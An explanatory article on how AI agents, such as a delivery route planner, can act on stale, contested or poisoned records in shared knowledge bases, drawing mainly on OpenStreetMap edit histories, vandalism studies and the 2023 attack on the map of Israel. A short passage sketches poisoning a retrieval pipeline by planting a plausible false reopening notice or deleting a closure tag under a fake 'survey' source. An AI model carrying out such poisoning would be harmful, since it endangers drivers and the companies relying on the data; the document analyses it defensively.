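# Risks of AI agents acting on stale, contested or poisoned shared knowledge bases

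## What are shared knowledge bases, and how do AI agents use them?

A shared knowledge base is a store of records that many people or programs write to and read from. Examples include Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap (a free map of the world that volunteers have edited since 2004), a company's internal documents, an army's database of targets, and notes shared by several AI programs. Increasingly, these records are read by AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as routing a vehicle or changing a file, rather than only answering questions. An agent often has no other information about what it is acting on, so an outdated, disputed or deliberately false record can lead directly to a bad action.

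Maps are a good place to study the problem because OpenStreetMap's edit history is public and large companies already depend on it. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Who uses OpenStreetMap?* lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Uber among the users. Some of them also edit the map. According to BloombergQuint's *Inside the ‘Wikipedia of Maps,’ Tensions Grow Over Corporate Influence*, company-linked accounts made nearly a quarter of all road edits by the end of 2018, and Amazon's logistics team was adding data from its delivery drivers.

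Map suppliers now market their data directly to AI developers. The Overture Maps Foundation, which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the mapping company TomTom set up in 2022 to pool open map data, promotes that data as a foundation for AI agents. In a July 2026 announcement, Overture Maps (2026) argued that agents without a shared reference for physical places risk "inaccurate or unsafe outputs". The announcement is a sales pitch centred on a permanent identifier for every place and road. An identifier can establish which bridge a record describes, but not whether the bridge is open today, which is harder to determine.

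The example from here on is an agent that plans routes for a delivery company. It looks up a bridge on the shortest route to a customer, finds a map record listing the bridge as open, and sends a van across. This process has several steps, each of which can fail on its own: someone observes the bridge, someone writes a record, software copies the record, and the agent retrieves the copy and acts on it.

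### From the bridge to the record

Map updates start with observation, so a road closure that nobody notices stays off the map. Mappers also leave out some closures they know about. In *road closure edit timing*, a message to OpenStreetMap's Massachusetts mailing list, a mapper described marking bridges impassable when they close for four months or more, but not for two weeks. The mapper's reason was that popular phone apps refresh their maps every month or two, so drivers could see a short closure after the bridge had reopened. An agent that reads the live map doesn't have this delay, but it may still route a van to a bridge that local mappers know is shut because they left the closure off the map.

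Someone then writes the record in OpenStreetMap, which has only three kinds of object, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Elements*. A node is a point with a latitude and a longitude. A way is an ordered list of up to 2,000 nodes, and represents a road, a river or the outline of a building. A relation links other objects, for instance to record that drivers may not turn from one road into another. Tags describe what an object is, using pairs of free text such as "highway=residential". Contributors follow conventions when choosing tags, but there is no fixed dictionary of them.

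A bridge is typically a short way with one tag for the road and another for the bridge, and usually no tag for "open". Mappers close a bridge by adding a tag such as "access=no", and routing software treats a road without such a tag as passable. So "open" often means only that nobody has reported otherwise. Overture had a similar problem with shops and other places. Overture Maps' *2026-05-20 release notes* (2026) describe a release that changed their default operating status from "open" to null, or unknown. Under the old default, that field alone could not show whether anyone had checked that a shop was open.

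Every edit to an object in OpenStreetMap creates a new version with its own number, timestamp and user, and the database keeps the old versions. Topf (2022) notes in *Evolution of the OSM Data Model*, a study commissioned by the OpenStreetMap Foundation, that nothing stops anybody from uploading a new version with a completely different meaning. The server does reject edits based on an outdated version, which prevents accidental overwriting, but an editor who disagrees with a change can download the current version and reverse it. Under this rule, called last write wins, the most recent edit becomes the current version.

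The reasons for an edit are stored separately from the object, in the changeset, a group of edits that one contributor uploads together. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Changeset* gives a limit of 10,000 objects and describes the usual labels, which are a comment, a source and the aerial imagery on the editor's screen. These labels hold much of a record's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and from what evidence. For example, OpenStreetMap guidance on sources distinguishes "survey", where the mapper saw the thing in person, from "extrapolation", which is a little better than guesswork. But contributors fill in the labels themselves, and anyone can type "survey". A program that downloads only the bridge gets a changeset number and must make a second request to learn the reasons.

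Timestamps can also be misread because they give the time of the last edit, and the editor may not have checked the bridge. If someone at home corrects the spelling of its name, the whole record looks fresh. The verification date, when someone last compared the record with the actual bridge, matters more to a routing agent. OpenStreetMap has an optional tag for this, which OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:survey:date* defines as the date when someone last surveyed or verified the feature in person.

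### From the record to the copy

Products that use OpenStreetMap commonly work from a snapshot, a copy of a knowledge base taken at one moment and used after the original has changed. The project publishes files of recent changes every minute, hour and day to keep copies current, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Planet.osm/diffs*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also hosts full weekly snapshots.

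OpenStreetMap's feed of changes can fail while the map itself keeps working. OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Post-mortem* (2025) describes a database error that stopped the production of change files at 21:33 on 25 June 2025, for about 16 hours. Volunteers could still edit the map for all but 25 minutes of that time, so the services that rely on these files fell behind the live database, including OpenStreetMap's own map images and place search. An automatic alert went out within seven minutes, but it didn't page anyone, and engineers began repairs the next morning. A routing agent using one of those services overnight would have received data that looked normal but was out of date.

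Longer delays are routine. Overture builds its road data from OpenStreetMap and adds material from TomTom and official sources, according to Overture Maps' *Transportation Guide*. In the release of 20 May 2026, OpenStreetMap supplied about 94 million kilometres of the network and TomTom supplied 1.5 million. The OpenStreetMap data in that release ended on 10 May, and the next release, described in Overture Maps' *2026-06-17 release notes* (2026), came four weeks later. By mid-June, even a company that installed every release on the day it appeared would have been planning with road data more than five weeks old.

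Corrections to a shared knowledge base reach copies of it with the same delay as new information. In August 2018, a vandal replaced the name of New York in OpenStreetMap with an antisemitic slur. OpenStreetMap (2018) reported that its community fixed the label within two hours. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) dates the edit to 10 August, but users of Snapchat and other apps saw the slur on 30 August because Mapbox, which supplied their maps, had taken in the bad version and processed it late. Mapbox's chief executive, Gundersen, wrote in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* that software had flagged the edit, but a human reviewer then approved it by mistake.

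Copying can also remove a record's history. The username, timestamp, version and changeset number are standard in the main database, but some third-party extracts omit them and keep only the current text.

### From the copy to the agent

Routing software can read map data directly. Agents built on language models also read documents, commonly through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a request and gives them to a language model to work from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. Suppose the delivery company's external sources are road notices and drivers' reports. Software cuts them into short passages and indexes each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. When the agent asks about the bridge, a search program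 retrieves the nearest passages and ranks them. Another program assembles the best ones into the text that the model will read. The model then generates an answer. The last stage covers delivery of the answer and any later repair.

Retrieval can go wrong even if every document was accurate when written. The index may predate the latest versions of the documents. Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate "the bridge has reopened" from the date of the notice. Ordinary similarity search ranks passages by how well they match the question, which has little to do with whether they are still true. Xu and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need to alter the model or the user's request, because controlling what the model reads can be enough.

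An agent may also read its own notes. Agent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and uses in a later one, and several agents may share it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on such systems and describes a process in which an agent observes, writes, validates, organizes, retrieves and acts. It found 269 works that deal with retrieval but only 87 that deal with validation, which should happen before an agent trusts a note. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only a note's content, not where it came from or what it may be used for. Summaries make this worse by merging many sourced observations into one unsourced statement. An old note can then override a fresh observation, because nothing marks the note as expired.

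An agent's world model is the stored description of the world that it plans from, whatever form it takes. (Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase more narrowly, for a neural network that predicts what will happen next.) OpenStreetMap's contributors similarly describe the map's objects as parts of a "conceptual data model of the physical world". A route planner finds a path through that model, so if a bridge is closed but the model marks it as open, the planner will treat it as usable.

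### Three versions of the bridge

The delivery agent's record can be wrong in three ways that matter here.

Information in a shared knowledge base may be stale, meaning it was true when written but no longer is. The county closes the bridge on 11 May, and a mapper adds the closure to OpenStreetMap that evening. But the agent plans from the Overture release, whose road data ends on 10 May. Until 17 June, even the newest available release will show the bridge as open.

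A contested record is one on which editors or sources disagree. One mapper finds a barrier across a bridge and adds "access=no". Another reads a notice that work starts next month and removes the tag, and the first puts it back. Both may be honest, and the agent's route depends on whose edit was the latest when someone copied the map. People can also agree about the bridge but differ over how to record it. In *River Street Bridge CLOSED*, Troxel (2022) replied to Bill Ricker, a Massachusetts mapper dealing with a real closure. Someone had suggested a plain "access=no" until more was known. Ricker thought that reasonable, but understood the project's guidance to rule it out for temporary closures of six months or less, so he entered a conditional six-month closure with a note to update it. Routing software that ignores conditional tags would treat that bridge as open.

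Poisoning means adding or altering records to mislead the systems that read them. In the bridge example, someone who wants to strand the company's vans could delete the correct closure tag from the map while the bridge is still shut, enter "survey" as the source and add a bland comment about finished works. The attacker could also leave the map alone and add a false reopening notice to the documents that the agent searches. Vandalism means edits that deliberately damage a shared record, whether or not an AI system is the target. It overlaps with poisoning but need not fool anyone, and the New York slur was obvious to everyone who saw it. Poison has to pass for an ordinary record, and Xu and colleagues report that recent attacks use fluent text that fits in with the documents around it.

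In all three versions, the agent's copy shows the same road over a bridge with no restriction, and nothing in that text points to the cause. The full edit history might, since it would show a last edit four years old in one case, eleven versions in a week in another, and a single change by a day-old account in the third. Even these are weak signs. Four-year-old records of bridges are often still correct, a burst of edits may be one careful person fixing the shape of a road, and new accounts often belong to honest beginners. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism* distinguishes simple mistakes from vandalism and advises mappers to assume good faith at first when they see strange edits. The signs can also conflict, because preferring the newest version is a sensible defence against staleness but makes the agent accept a poisoned edit whenever that edit is the latest.

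The remedy depends on the cause. Checking the bridge again or getting a newer copy fixes a stale record. If the record is contested, the agent has to find out who disagrees and on what evidence. If it was poisoned, someone has to correct it and also trace what else the same contributor changed.

### Why acting raises the stakes

If a dispatcher asks a language model whether a bridge is open and gets a wrong answer, they can still phone the county or look at a traffic camera before sending a van. If an agent dispatches the van itself, nobody checks the answer first unless someone has built in that step. The van may only meet a barrier and lose twenty minutes turning round. But the agent could also send a heavy lorry onto a bridge that engineers closed because it can no longer take the weight.

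Many actions cannot be undone. Ding and colleagues give payments, messages and deleted files as examples of effects that an agent writes into systems it does not own. Often the best available repair is compensation, such as a refund for a wrong charge. They found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works, a count that combines restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world, which is the rarest of the three. Restoring the agent's own memory can add to the damage. An agent that resumes from an earlier checkpoint may send a slightly different version of a request it has already made, and the outside system may treat it as new and pay twice.

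A bad record in a shared knowledge base can misdirect every agent that reads it, on the same morning and at the same bridge, whereas an old paper map misleads only the driver using it. To find the other vans that relied on the bad record and call them back, the company needs each agent to have logged which version of the record it used.

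## How do crowd-maintained maps fall out of date?

A record on a volunteer map goes stale when the world changes and nobody goes back to check. OpenStreetMap's volunteers choose their own work, and most would rather add new records than recheck old ones. A missing street leaves a visible gap, and whoever fills it can see the result. Outdated records are harder to spot, since a café that closed last year still appears on the map. And a volunteer who checks a café and finds it still open has nothing to change on the map.

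Some mappers doubt that volunteers will recheck map entries. In a 2020 discussion on an OpenStreetMap mailing list, one contributor wrote that asking people to go around checking refill points was "expecting far too much". Ramm (2020), in *Rarely verified and third-party data staleness in OpenStreetMap*, replied that it could only work as a game, with an app prompting people who already happened to be standing outside. Hristova, Mashhadi and colleagues, in *Mapping Community Engagement with Urban Crowd-Sourcing*, also describe activity that declines over time, which leaves the long-term upkeep of such maps in doubt.

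### Active mappers and current data

Neis (2014), in *Analysis of User-generated Geodata Quality*, concluded that small mapping communities cannot guarantee continued corrections, so their maps become outdated. He compared 12 large urban areas using OpenStreetMap's full edit history up to 19 October 2012. On average, only about 16% of the people who had ever added a point in one of these areas had done so between August and October 2012. Areas with more contributors gained more new objects that year, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Cairo, Johannesburg, Seoul and Los Angeles had less current data than the other cities.

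The correlation is weaker support for this than it looks, because it includes new objects. More people will add more objects whether or not anyone rechecks the old ones. Neis also compared the dates of objects' latest versions with the dates of their first versions. In Berlin, the two sets of dates looked alike despite the city's large community, which means most objects had not been edited since they were created. Sydney had some of the freshest data, probably because local mappers had to collect part of the city again. OpenStreetMap had changed its licence in 2012 and deleted the work of contributors who had not agreed to the new terms.

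Where the mappers live also matters. Among the most active contributors to Istanbul's map, more than half did most of their mapping over 1,000 kilometres away, and in Cairo the share was almost half. Someone that far away can trace a new road from an aerial photograph, but will not walk past a bridge and notice a barrier across it. According to *Geographic Biases are ‘Born, not Made’*, people who focus on poorer and rural places tend to contribute for shorter periods. Quattrone, Dittus and Capra (2017), in *Work always in progress*, found that the extent of maintenance varied substantially across 117 countries.

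### Imports that nobody maintains

An import copies an existing dataset into the map in bulk, so an area can have a full set of roads before it has any mappers. The best-studied case is TIGER, the US Census Bureau's road data, which OpenStreetMap imported in 2007. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *TIGER fixup* calls it a great foundation but warns of inaccurate positions and tags. Richard (2015), a mapper, compared the rural United States to a barely mapped country whose import had "languished untouched". Rural areas cover 72% of the nation's land and hold 15% of its people. In the forum thread *TIGER data quality*, a Utah mapper complained of a huge number of rural roads that match nothing on the ground. Some of those roads may never have existed, so they would be errors rather than stale records, but they also stay on the map because there are too few mappers to fix them.

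Mappers argued for years over whether imports discourage a local community or help to start one. Ramm (2017), in *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"*, called this a largely unproven matter of belief and pointed to a study that could test it. That study, *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities*, analyzed more than 350 million contributions. Through an oversight, about 60% of US counties had received a complete census map and the rest had received less complete versions. Because nobody had chosen which counties got the better data, later differences between the two groups are more likely to come from the import itself. Counties with the fuller map saw significantly fewer later contributions and less activity per contributor, and the fuller import was also associated with lower long-term quality.

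The suggested explanation is that people look after what they feel they own, and a finished map leaves them little to make their own. However, densely populated urban areas benefited from the fuller import, and it didn't put off the most committed mappers. The finding is therefore a warning about imports into places with few mappers, which is where an import is most tempting.

Clean-up of TIGER has been slow but steady. *TIGER node/way burndown* (bdiscoe, 2018) counted the imported roads and other lines that nobody had edited since the import. The count fell from 8.00 million in June 2015 to 6.08 million three years later, a drop of about 1,700 a day. At that rate, clearing the rest would take until 2028. Other mappers objected in the comments that plenty of untouched TIGER data is fine as it is. The count therefore includes roads that don't need correcting.

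AI-generated map data may also be falling out of date. Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* reports that mappers modify AI-generated buildings less often than buildings people drew, and takes this as a sign that nobody is continuously updating the AI-generated ones. The lower rate could also mean that their outlines needed less correction.

### How much of the map is out of date?

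The most direct way to measure a map's delay is to compare the date something changed with the date the change appeared on the map. Juhász (2021), in *Towards understanding the temporal accuracy of OpenStreetMap*, designed such a test using 216 road projects from Florida's transport department, which records completion dates. Starting from each completion date, a program searched the map's edits near the site week by week until it found the matching change. In the paper's worked example, a roundabout finished on 3 July 2019 appeared on the map on 13 July 2020, just over a year later. One example cannot establish a typical delay. Juhász also excluded routine work such as bridge repairs, reasoning that mappers are less likely to record it, so the test reveals little about cases like the delivery agent's closed bridge.

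Shops change faster than roads. In *Mapping Local POIs Part 3*, alan_gr (2024) describes a street-by-street survey of points of interest (POIs), such as shops, cafés and dentists, in four adjoining neighbourhoods of Málaga between August and October 2024. Of the 267 places already on the map, 209 (78%) needed no major change. The others had closed, changed their name or become something else, such as a greengrocer that was now a coworking centre. The survey also found many places that had never been mapped. Counting those, only 53% of places had been mapped correctly at the start, which was much lower than the mapper had expected.

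A companion post, *Mapping Local POIs Part 4* (alan_gr, 2024), gives a change rate, meaning how often, on average, the fact behind a record changes. alan_gr looked for the 237 places that were on the map in August 2019 five years later. Only 57% were still the same kind of business under the same name, which implies that 10% to 11% changed each year. At that rate, a perfect map of a neighbourhood would fall to 78% correct in a little over two years if nobody updated it.

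Survival varied widely by type of business. Only 5 of the 15 clothes shops survived, a loss of about 20% a year, while all 15 healthcare businesses were still there and 13 had kept their names. The sample is small and covers one corner of one city, and the mapper says only that the 2019 map was "probably" accurate. Even so, the overall rate is in line with a much older guess by Cohan (2009), in *Proposal:Last checked*, that 10% to 20% of local restaurants changed their name or cuisine within a year.

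A mathematical study of access to city amenities, *Using Persistent Homology to Analyze Access to Heterogeneous-Quality Resources and Heterogeneous-Severity Nuisances* (2026), began with 949 Chicago bars and pubs from OpenStreetMap data downloaded in 2023. The researchers looked up each one on Google and removed those that had closed or that they could not match, which left 734. They attributed the 23% loss to "likely" outdated data in OpenStreetMap. Some of it may come from failed matches or errors in Google's data, and the comparison could not detect new bars missing from OpenStreetMap.

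AI systems already recommend closed businesses. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) checked AI recommendations of restaurants, cafés and bars against a census of the local market. The systems recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, while only one name, mentioned 10 times, was probably invented. The true number of stale recommendations may be higher, because the researchers could not match about 1,500 mentions to any venue.

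### Why the last-edit date misleads

Surveys like these are expensive, and often there is no better map to compare with, so researchers try to judge how current a map is from its own edit history. They call this intrinsic quality assessment. In a paper included in Neis's thesis, Barron, Neis and Zipf (2014) presented software that calculates more than 25 quality indicators this way, including the date of each object's last edit. The argument for using this date is that the last person to edit an object takes responsibility for it and indirectly confirms it by uploading the new version.

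The same paper notes that an old date does not necessarily mean a record is outdated. If somebody mapped a bridge completely and correctly in 2015, and the bridge has not changed, nobody has a reason to edit it. The paper suggests checking the surrounding records. If mappers have recently edited all of them, they may well have seen the old record and found nothing to fix. That inference is reasonable on a street where people have been surveying shops on foot, but much weaker if the recent edits came from someone at home tracing buildings, who could not have seen a barrier on the bridge.

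A recent edit date can be worse than an old one, because it looks reassuring. The latest edit may have only fixed a spelling, or it may have added an error to a correct record. In *1,934 Unreviewed TIGER Road Segments Are Breaking Public Transit in Hamilton County*, a daily rider of an on-demand bus service in Ohio investigated why drivers kept going to the wrong street. The map had a false one-way tag on a dead-end road, so the routing software found a legal way in but no legal way out, and treated the street as unreachable. The map also had a gap where two parts of a street should have joined. The rider blamed the old census import, since both roads still had the tag "tiger:reviewed=no", as did 1,934 road segments in that service zone.

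Minh Nguyen, a local mapper, looked up the history and replied on 5 May 2026 that the import was not the cause. A novice had added the one-way tag three years earlier, and a more experienced mapper had broken the junction the week before. Most mappers never delete the "reviewed=no" tag, even after correcting everything about a road. A filter that trusted recent edits would have accepted the broken junction, and one that rejected old or unreviewed roads would have discarded a lot of good data.

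Edit dates and histories can also mislead for technical reasons. A road's shape depends on the positions of its nodes, but Barron, Neis and Zipf point out that moving an existing node does not create a new version of the road, so a mapper can realign a road without changing its date. Until 2011, a bug in one editing program raised the version numbers of objects that nobody had edited. Mappers also sometimes replace one object with another, and a program that reads only the current object's history would miss everything before the replacement. *OpenStreetMap history for intrinsic quality assessment* (Minghini and Frassinelli, 2019) gives the example of the Louvre, which used to be represented by an object with a different number.

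Edits to a crowd-maintained map don't always reflect changes on the street. Vidal-Tortosa, Maciejewska and Marquet (2026), in *Validating OpenStreetMap for detecting cycling-infrastructure change*, compared Barcelona's mapped cycle lanes at the start of 2016 and the start of 2024, then checked a sample of the differences in dated street photographs. They found that 34 of the 44 lanes that had appeared on the map were new, but only 2 of the 7 that had disappeared from it were gone from the street. With only seven cases, the true share of deletions that reflect a real removal could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 64%, but the result is still a reason not to read a deletion as proof that something closed.

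The researchers also report that the map missed none of the real changes in their sample. They sampled added lanes, removed lanes and streets with no lane, but no lanes that the map showed in both years. They therefore could not have detected a lane that the city had removed but the map still showed, which is the kind of stale record that matters most to an agent.

### Check dates and survey apps

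An object's edit date doesn't show when someone last verified it, so OpenStreetMap contributors have tried to record that date separately. In 2009, Cohan proposed a "last_checked" tag to help mappers find objects in their area that needed another look. The community abandoned that version, but the same idea survives in "survey:date" and in "check_date", which gives the day someone last checked an object. Mappers can also attach a check date to a single property, such as a shop's opening hours, to avoid implying that they checked everything else.

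StreetComplete, a phone app, comes close to the game that Ramm had in mind. It shows people simple questions about things near them, turns the answers into tags, and repeats the questions after some years. If the answer is the same, the app adds a check date, because otherwise the visit would not be recorded. If the answer is different, the edit itself shows that someone was there, so a separate date is less necessary. A missing check date therefore does not prove that nobody has checked. The app has also used the last-edit date to help decide when to repeat a question, so an unrelated edit to a street could delay a new check of its surface by years.

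Check dates are optional and cover only a small part of the map. OpenStreetMap held 12.28 billion objects and 4.03 billion tags of every kind on 29 November 2026, according to taginfo's *Database* (2026), so at least two thirds of the objects must have no tag at all, and thus no check date. Most of those are points that give roads and buildings their shape, so missing check dates matter more for the roads and shops that do have tags. For these, an agent will usually have only the edit history to judge whether the data is current. Tools that make this history easy to read have had few users. Minghini and Frassinelli's web application, which maps the age of objects in any chosen area, had between 50 and 100 users in June and July 2022, according to HeiGIT's *How to become ohsome part 13*.

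Other developers are trying to update maps without needing a volunteer to visit each place. *MAPS* (2026) describes AI agents that identify businesses in street photographs taken by the public, match them to an existing database and update individual details. The photograph provides evidence for the update, but the update cannot be more current than the photograph.

### When automatic expiry fails

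A map can also be designed to remove old information automatically. Google Maps does this with drivers' reports of crashes, roadworks and objects on the road. The app asks other users whether the hazard is still there, and if nobody confirms it, the report expires. This suits facts that change within hours, and no volunteer has to come back to delete old reports. However, a real hazard on a quiet road may disappear from the map because nobody drove past to confirm it.

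In October 2026, Google Maps failed to clear old incident reports on time in parts of the United States. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 12 October that alerts were staying on the map for hours or even days, and that one user had complained about the problem a week earlier. The fault affected both the phone app and the website. Users in Chicago saw it, and McNeal found clusters of reports around Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City. When the article appeared, Google had not commented and the cause was unknown, though McNeal thought it might lie in Google's servers.

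When old reports expire properly, drivers learn to assume that any report still on the map is recent. During the fault that assumption was wrong, but the only visible difference was that the map had more alerts than usual. A delivery agent that stored the time of each original report could have applied its own age limit and ignored the old ones. If it relied on Google to remove them, it would have kept sending vans around crashes that had been cleared days before.

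## What do edit wars and vandalism do to a shared map?

Map records also become wrong because people edit them badly, whether by accident, in a dispute or on purpose. Volunteers often fix these edits within a day or two, much faster than they notice that a shop has closed. But if someone copies the map before the fix, the copy can keep the error for weeks after the original is corrected.

### Mistakes, spam and vandalism

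The OpenStreetMap Wiki defines vandalism as intentionally ignoring the community's agreed norms for editing data. The same page lists spam, copyright infringement and edit wars as similar kinds of bad editing that call for the same remedies. In an edit war, editors who disagree repeatedly reverse each other's edits. On the wiki's discussion page, an editor asked whether that list contradicts the definition. Both sides in an edit war may think they are upholding the norms, so "vandalism" describes them poorly.

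Ballatore (2014), in *Defacing the map*, defines "carto-vandalism" as an act that intentionally makes a map less useful to most of its users. Ballatore studied incidents that contributors reported to OpenStreetMap and to WikiMapia, a commercial map that anyone can edit, and sorted them into six types by motive.

| Type | Usual motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Boredom, or frustration with the editing software | Deleting a river or moving points at random |
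| Ideological | Political, religious or ethnic conflict | Giving the Assad family's home village in Syria an insulting name |
| Fantasy | Humour or self-expression | "West Harrisburg", an invented town in Illinois |
| Artistic | Self-expression | A picture drawn with map shapes |
| Industrial | Indirect profit | Sabotaging a competitor's map |
| Spam | Direct profit | Tagging nightclubs as tourist attractions |

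Ballatore considered industrial sabotage the least likely of these. In 2012, leading OpenStreetMap members traced vandalism to Google's network, but low-ranking contractors seem to have done it on their own. Spam is more common and harder to define. WikiMapia's contributors, for example, debated whether a shoe repairer's name and web address were advertising or useful information.

Some of this damage is harmless to a routing agent. A picture drawn in the middle of the Atlantic won't divert a van, but an invented street or the deletion of a real one might.

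It is often impossible to tell an editor's intent from the edit. Ballatore describes a wide grey area between incompetence and malice, and notes that users of one OpenStreetMap editing program might not have realised they were changing the public map. Two cases from 2026 show how alike the results can look. In the first, a mapper had added hundreds of surveillance cameras in a very small neighbourhood. Ramm removed them and, writing for the Data Working Group (the volunteers who handle serious vandalism and disputes for the OpenStreetMap Foundation), asked whether the mapper's phone app had gone wrong. The mapper was blocked for one day. That August, a different account added fictional cameras arranged to spell offensive words, and Ramm blocked it for ten years (*DeFlockerBlocker2026 blocked by woodpeck*).

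Under the project's guidelines, mappers should revert an obscene or provably malicious edit at once, restoring the earlier version. If an edit looks like a local mistake, they should write politely to the person who made it and wait 24 to 48 hours for an answer. This is fair to beginners, but it can leave a plausible false edit on the map longer than an obvious one. If someone quietly removed the closure tag from the delivery company's bridge, mappers who noticed could wait a day or two before restoring it.

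### How common are edit wars?

Genuine edit wars seem to be rare on OpenStreetMap. Emacsen, who was a member of the project's Data Working Group, estimated in *Edit Wars in OpenStreetMap* that there was at most one every six months. Emacsen wrote that the group more often dealt with bulk imports that broke the project's rules, vandalism, and arguments over tags, which were usually one user against everyone else.

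Edit wars were almost always political, with two groups claiming the same land or calling it by different names. Ballatore's examples include the name of Jerusalem and place names in Crimea.

Emacsen's explanation is that mappers can settle most other disagreements by visiting the place. Wikipedia's editors have to decide which published source to believe, whereas OpenStreetMap favors the person who has been there, even over official government data. A visit can show whether there is a barrier across a bridge, but not which country owns the land under it. Emacsen also pointed out that OpenStreetMap doesn't allow anonymous edits and that, at the time, only about 2,000 people edited the map on a typical day, so troublemakers were easy to spot.

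The estimate is based on disputes that reached the working group, so it leaves out those that mappers settled privately. Two mappers might undo each other's changes to a bridge three times and then sort it out by private message. Nobody would count that as an edit war, but a routing agent that copied the map while it showed the incorrect version would still have the wrong data about the bridge.

### Who vandalizes the map, and how long does it last?

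Vandalism makes up a small share of edits. *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (Juhász, Novack and colleagues, 2020), a study of Pokémon GO players, cites an estimate of 0.2% for OpenStreetMap, compared with 3% to 5% in a study of 174 random Wikipedia articles. The OpenStreetMap figure comes from the detection system of Mapbox, the map supplier behind the 2018 New York incident, so it excludes any vandalism that system missed.

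In *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, Neis (2017) inspected roughly 1,200 suspicious changesets by hand over four weeks in January and February 2017. Most looked suspicious because a new contributor had deleted or invented objects. He posted questions on 283 of the changesets. About 45% of those were related to vandalism, and other mappers had already reverted 24% without saying so in the discussion. If he questioned all the vandalism he found, it made up about one in ten of the suspicious changesets. He did not measure how long the damage lasted.

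Only 20 of the people whose edits Neis questioned replied. Nearly all were friendly, and they typically thanked him or explained that they hadn't known their changes would go into the live database. They may not be representative, since vandals have less reason to answer. In South Africa, Neis often found newcomers to humanitarian mapping projects deleting buildings and redrawing them more or less the same. The map looked much as before, but the new buildings lacked the old ones' edit history.

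Juhász and colleagues measured how long damage to the map lasted. Pokémon GO is a phone game in which players walk around real places to catch virtual creatures, and it uses OpenStreetMap data to help decide where the creatures appear. Some players worked this out and began editing the map. For example, a fake lake inside an apartment complex could bring water creatures to a player who never left home.

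The researchers found such edits by searching all OpenStreetMap changesets up to the end of 2019 for comments that mentioned both Pokémon and a repair, such as "revert" or "fix". They then traced each repair to the edit it had undone, using either a changeset number in the comment or the previous version of the repaired objects. They identified 2,058 vandalism changesets, which affected 10,543 map features. Parks made up 27% of the new features, dedicated footways 15% and water 5%. The players also changed existing features, often relabeling grass and other open ground as parks.

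The 815 vandals were mostly beginners who soon stopped. Their accounts had a median age of 46 minutes, and 94% of the vandals kept their damage within about 5 kilometres. Only 174 people did the repairs, and their accounts had a median age of almost five years. Slightly under half of the repairers worked far from home with no clear geographic focus, but this group fixed almost three quarters of the damage.

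The repairers fixed 12% of the vandalism within an hour and 65% within a day, but 16.5% stayed on the map for more than a week. They became faster over the years, and were also faster in months with a lot of vandalism. These figures are probably too favourable, because the method could only find damage that somebody had already repaired. It would miss a false footpath that nobody noticed. False footpaths are also a more serious problem for an agent than graffiti, since the agent could send a walking or cycling courier down one.

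### The attack on the map of Israel

In October 2023, vandals damaged the map of Israel faster than volunteers could repair it. Grinberger and Minghini (2024), in *What happens when VGI is threatened*, reconstructed what happened from chat messages, forum discussions and software-development records. (VGI stands for volunteered geographic information, an academic term for data like OpenStreetMap's.)

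On 20 October, while Israel was carrying out airstrikes on Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October, two members of an Israeli mappers' group on Telegram reported offensive comments on their recent edits. One of them noticed that the commenter was also deleting and distorting map data. By the next day, the group realised that three new accounts were doing this on a large scale. The vandals did not hide their purpose, and wrote political slogans in their changeset comments.

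The Data Working Group banned the accounts, but new ones replaced them over the next few days. Together they made tens of thousands of similar edits and deleted most of the data for Tel Aviv. The vandals' scripts distorted random objects that crossed the area of Israel, including coastlines that extend far beyond it, so the damage reached Cyprus, Turkey and Crete. Another user responded by "annexing" part of the Gaza Strip on the map.

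CTech's *Anti-Israel activists attempt to ‘wipe Tel Aviv off the map'* reported that Israeli editors quickly detected and stopped the user who had deleted the city. Repairing the map was much harder. OpenStreetMap's tools can revert a changeset only if nobody has since edited the same objects. Several vandals had edited the same objects, and well-meaning mappers had then tried to fix them by hand, so undoing the latest edit often restored another bad version. The volunteer leading the repair started with 66,000 points and 3,000 roads and other lines. During the repair, some points were still in the wrong place and some lines had lost their tags. Routing software cannot recognise a road without its tags, so an agent that copied the map then could have received a half-repaired road network.

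### What a limit on new accounts costs

The attack led OpenStreetMap to limit how fast new accounts can edit. Developers had discussed the idea on GitHub for some time. After the attack, a member of the Data Working Group pointed the Israeli mappers to a forum discussion of the limit. The mappers argued for it there and on GitHub, and the project then introduced it.

Under the original rule, a new account could make 1,000 edits an hour on its first day, and the limit rose to 100,000 an hour over its first week. A simple rectangular building takes five edits, one for each corner and one for the outline, so the first-day limit allowed about 200 buildings an hour. This is plenty for most beginners. But humanitarian organizations hold mapathons, where dozens of people create accounts and spend an evening tracing buildings from aerial images, and some participants soon found that they could not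 upload their work.

HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* estimated the side effects by applying the limit to edits from between January and 22 October 2023, before the limit existed. Of about 132,000 new contributors, 3,304 (2.5%) would have hit it. The Data Working Group had blocked only 294 of these for vandalism, while 1,904 were working on humanitarian mapping projects. The limit would have missed another 601 people whom the working group blocked.

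The limit looks better if one counts changesets instead of people. Of the changesets that would have hit the limit, 69% came from 134 accounts that were later deleted. HeiGIT left these accounts out of its original analysis and added them in February 2024. Vandals probably deleted some of them to hide what they had done. OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q3 2023* describes vandals deleting their own accounts, and the project later slowed down account deletion. But the public list of deleted accounts doesn't give reasons, so nobody can tell how many belonged to vandals.

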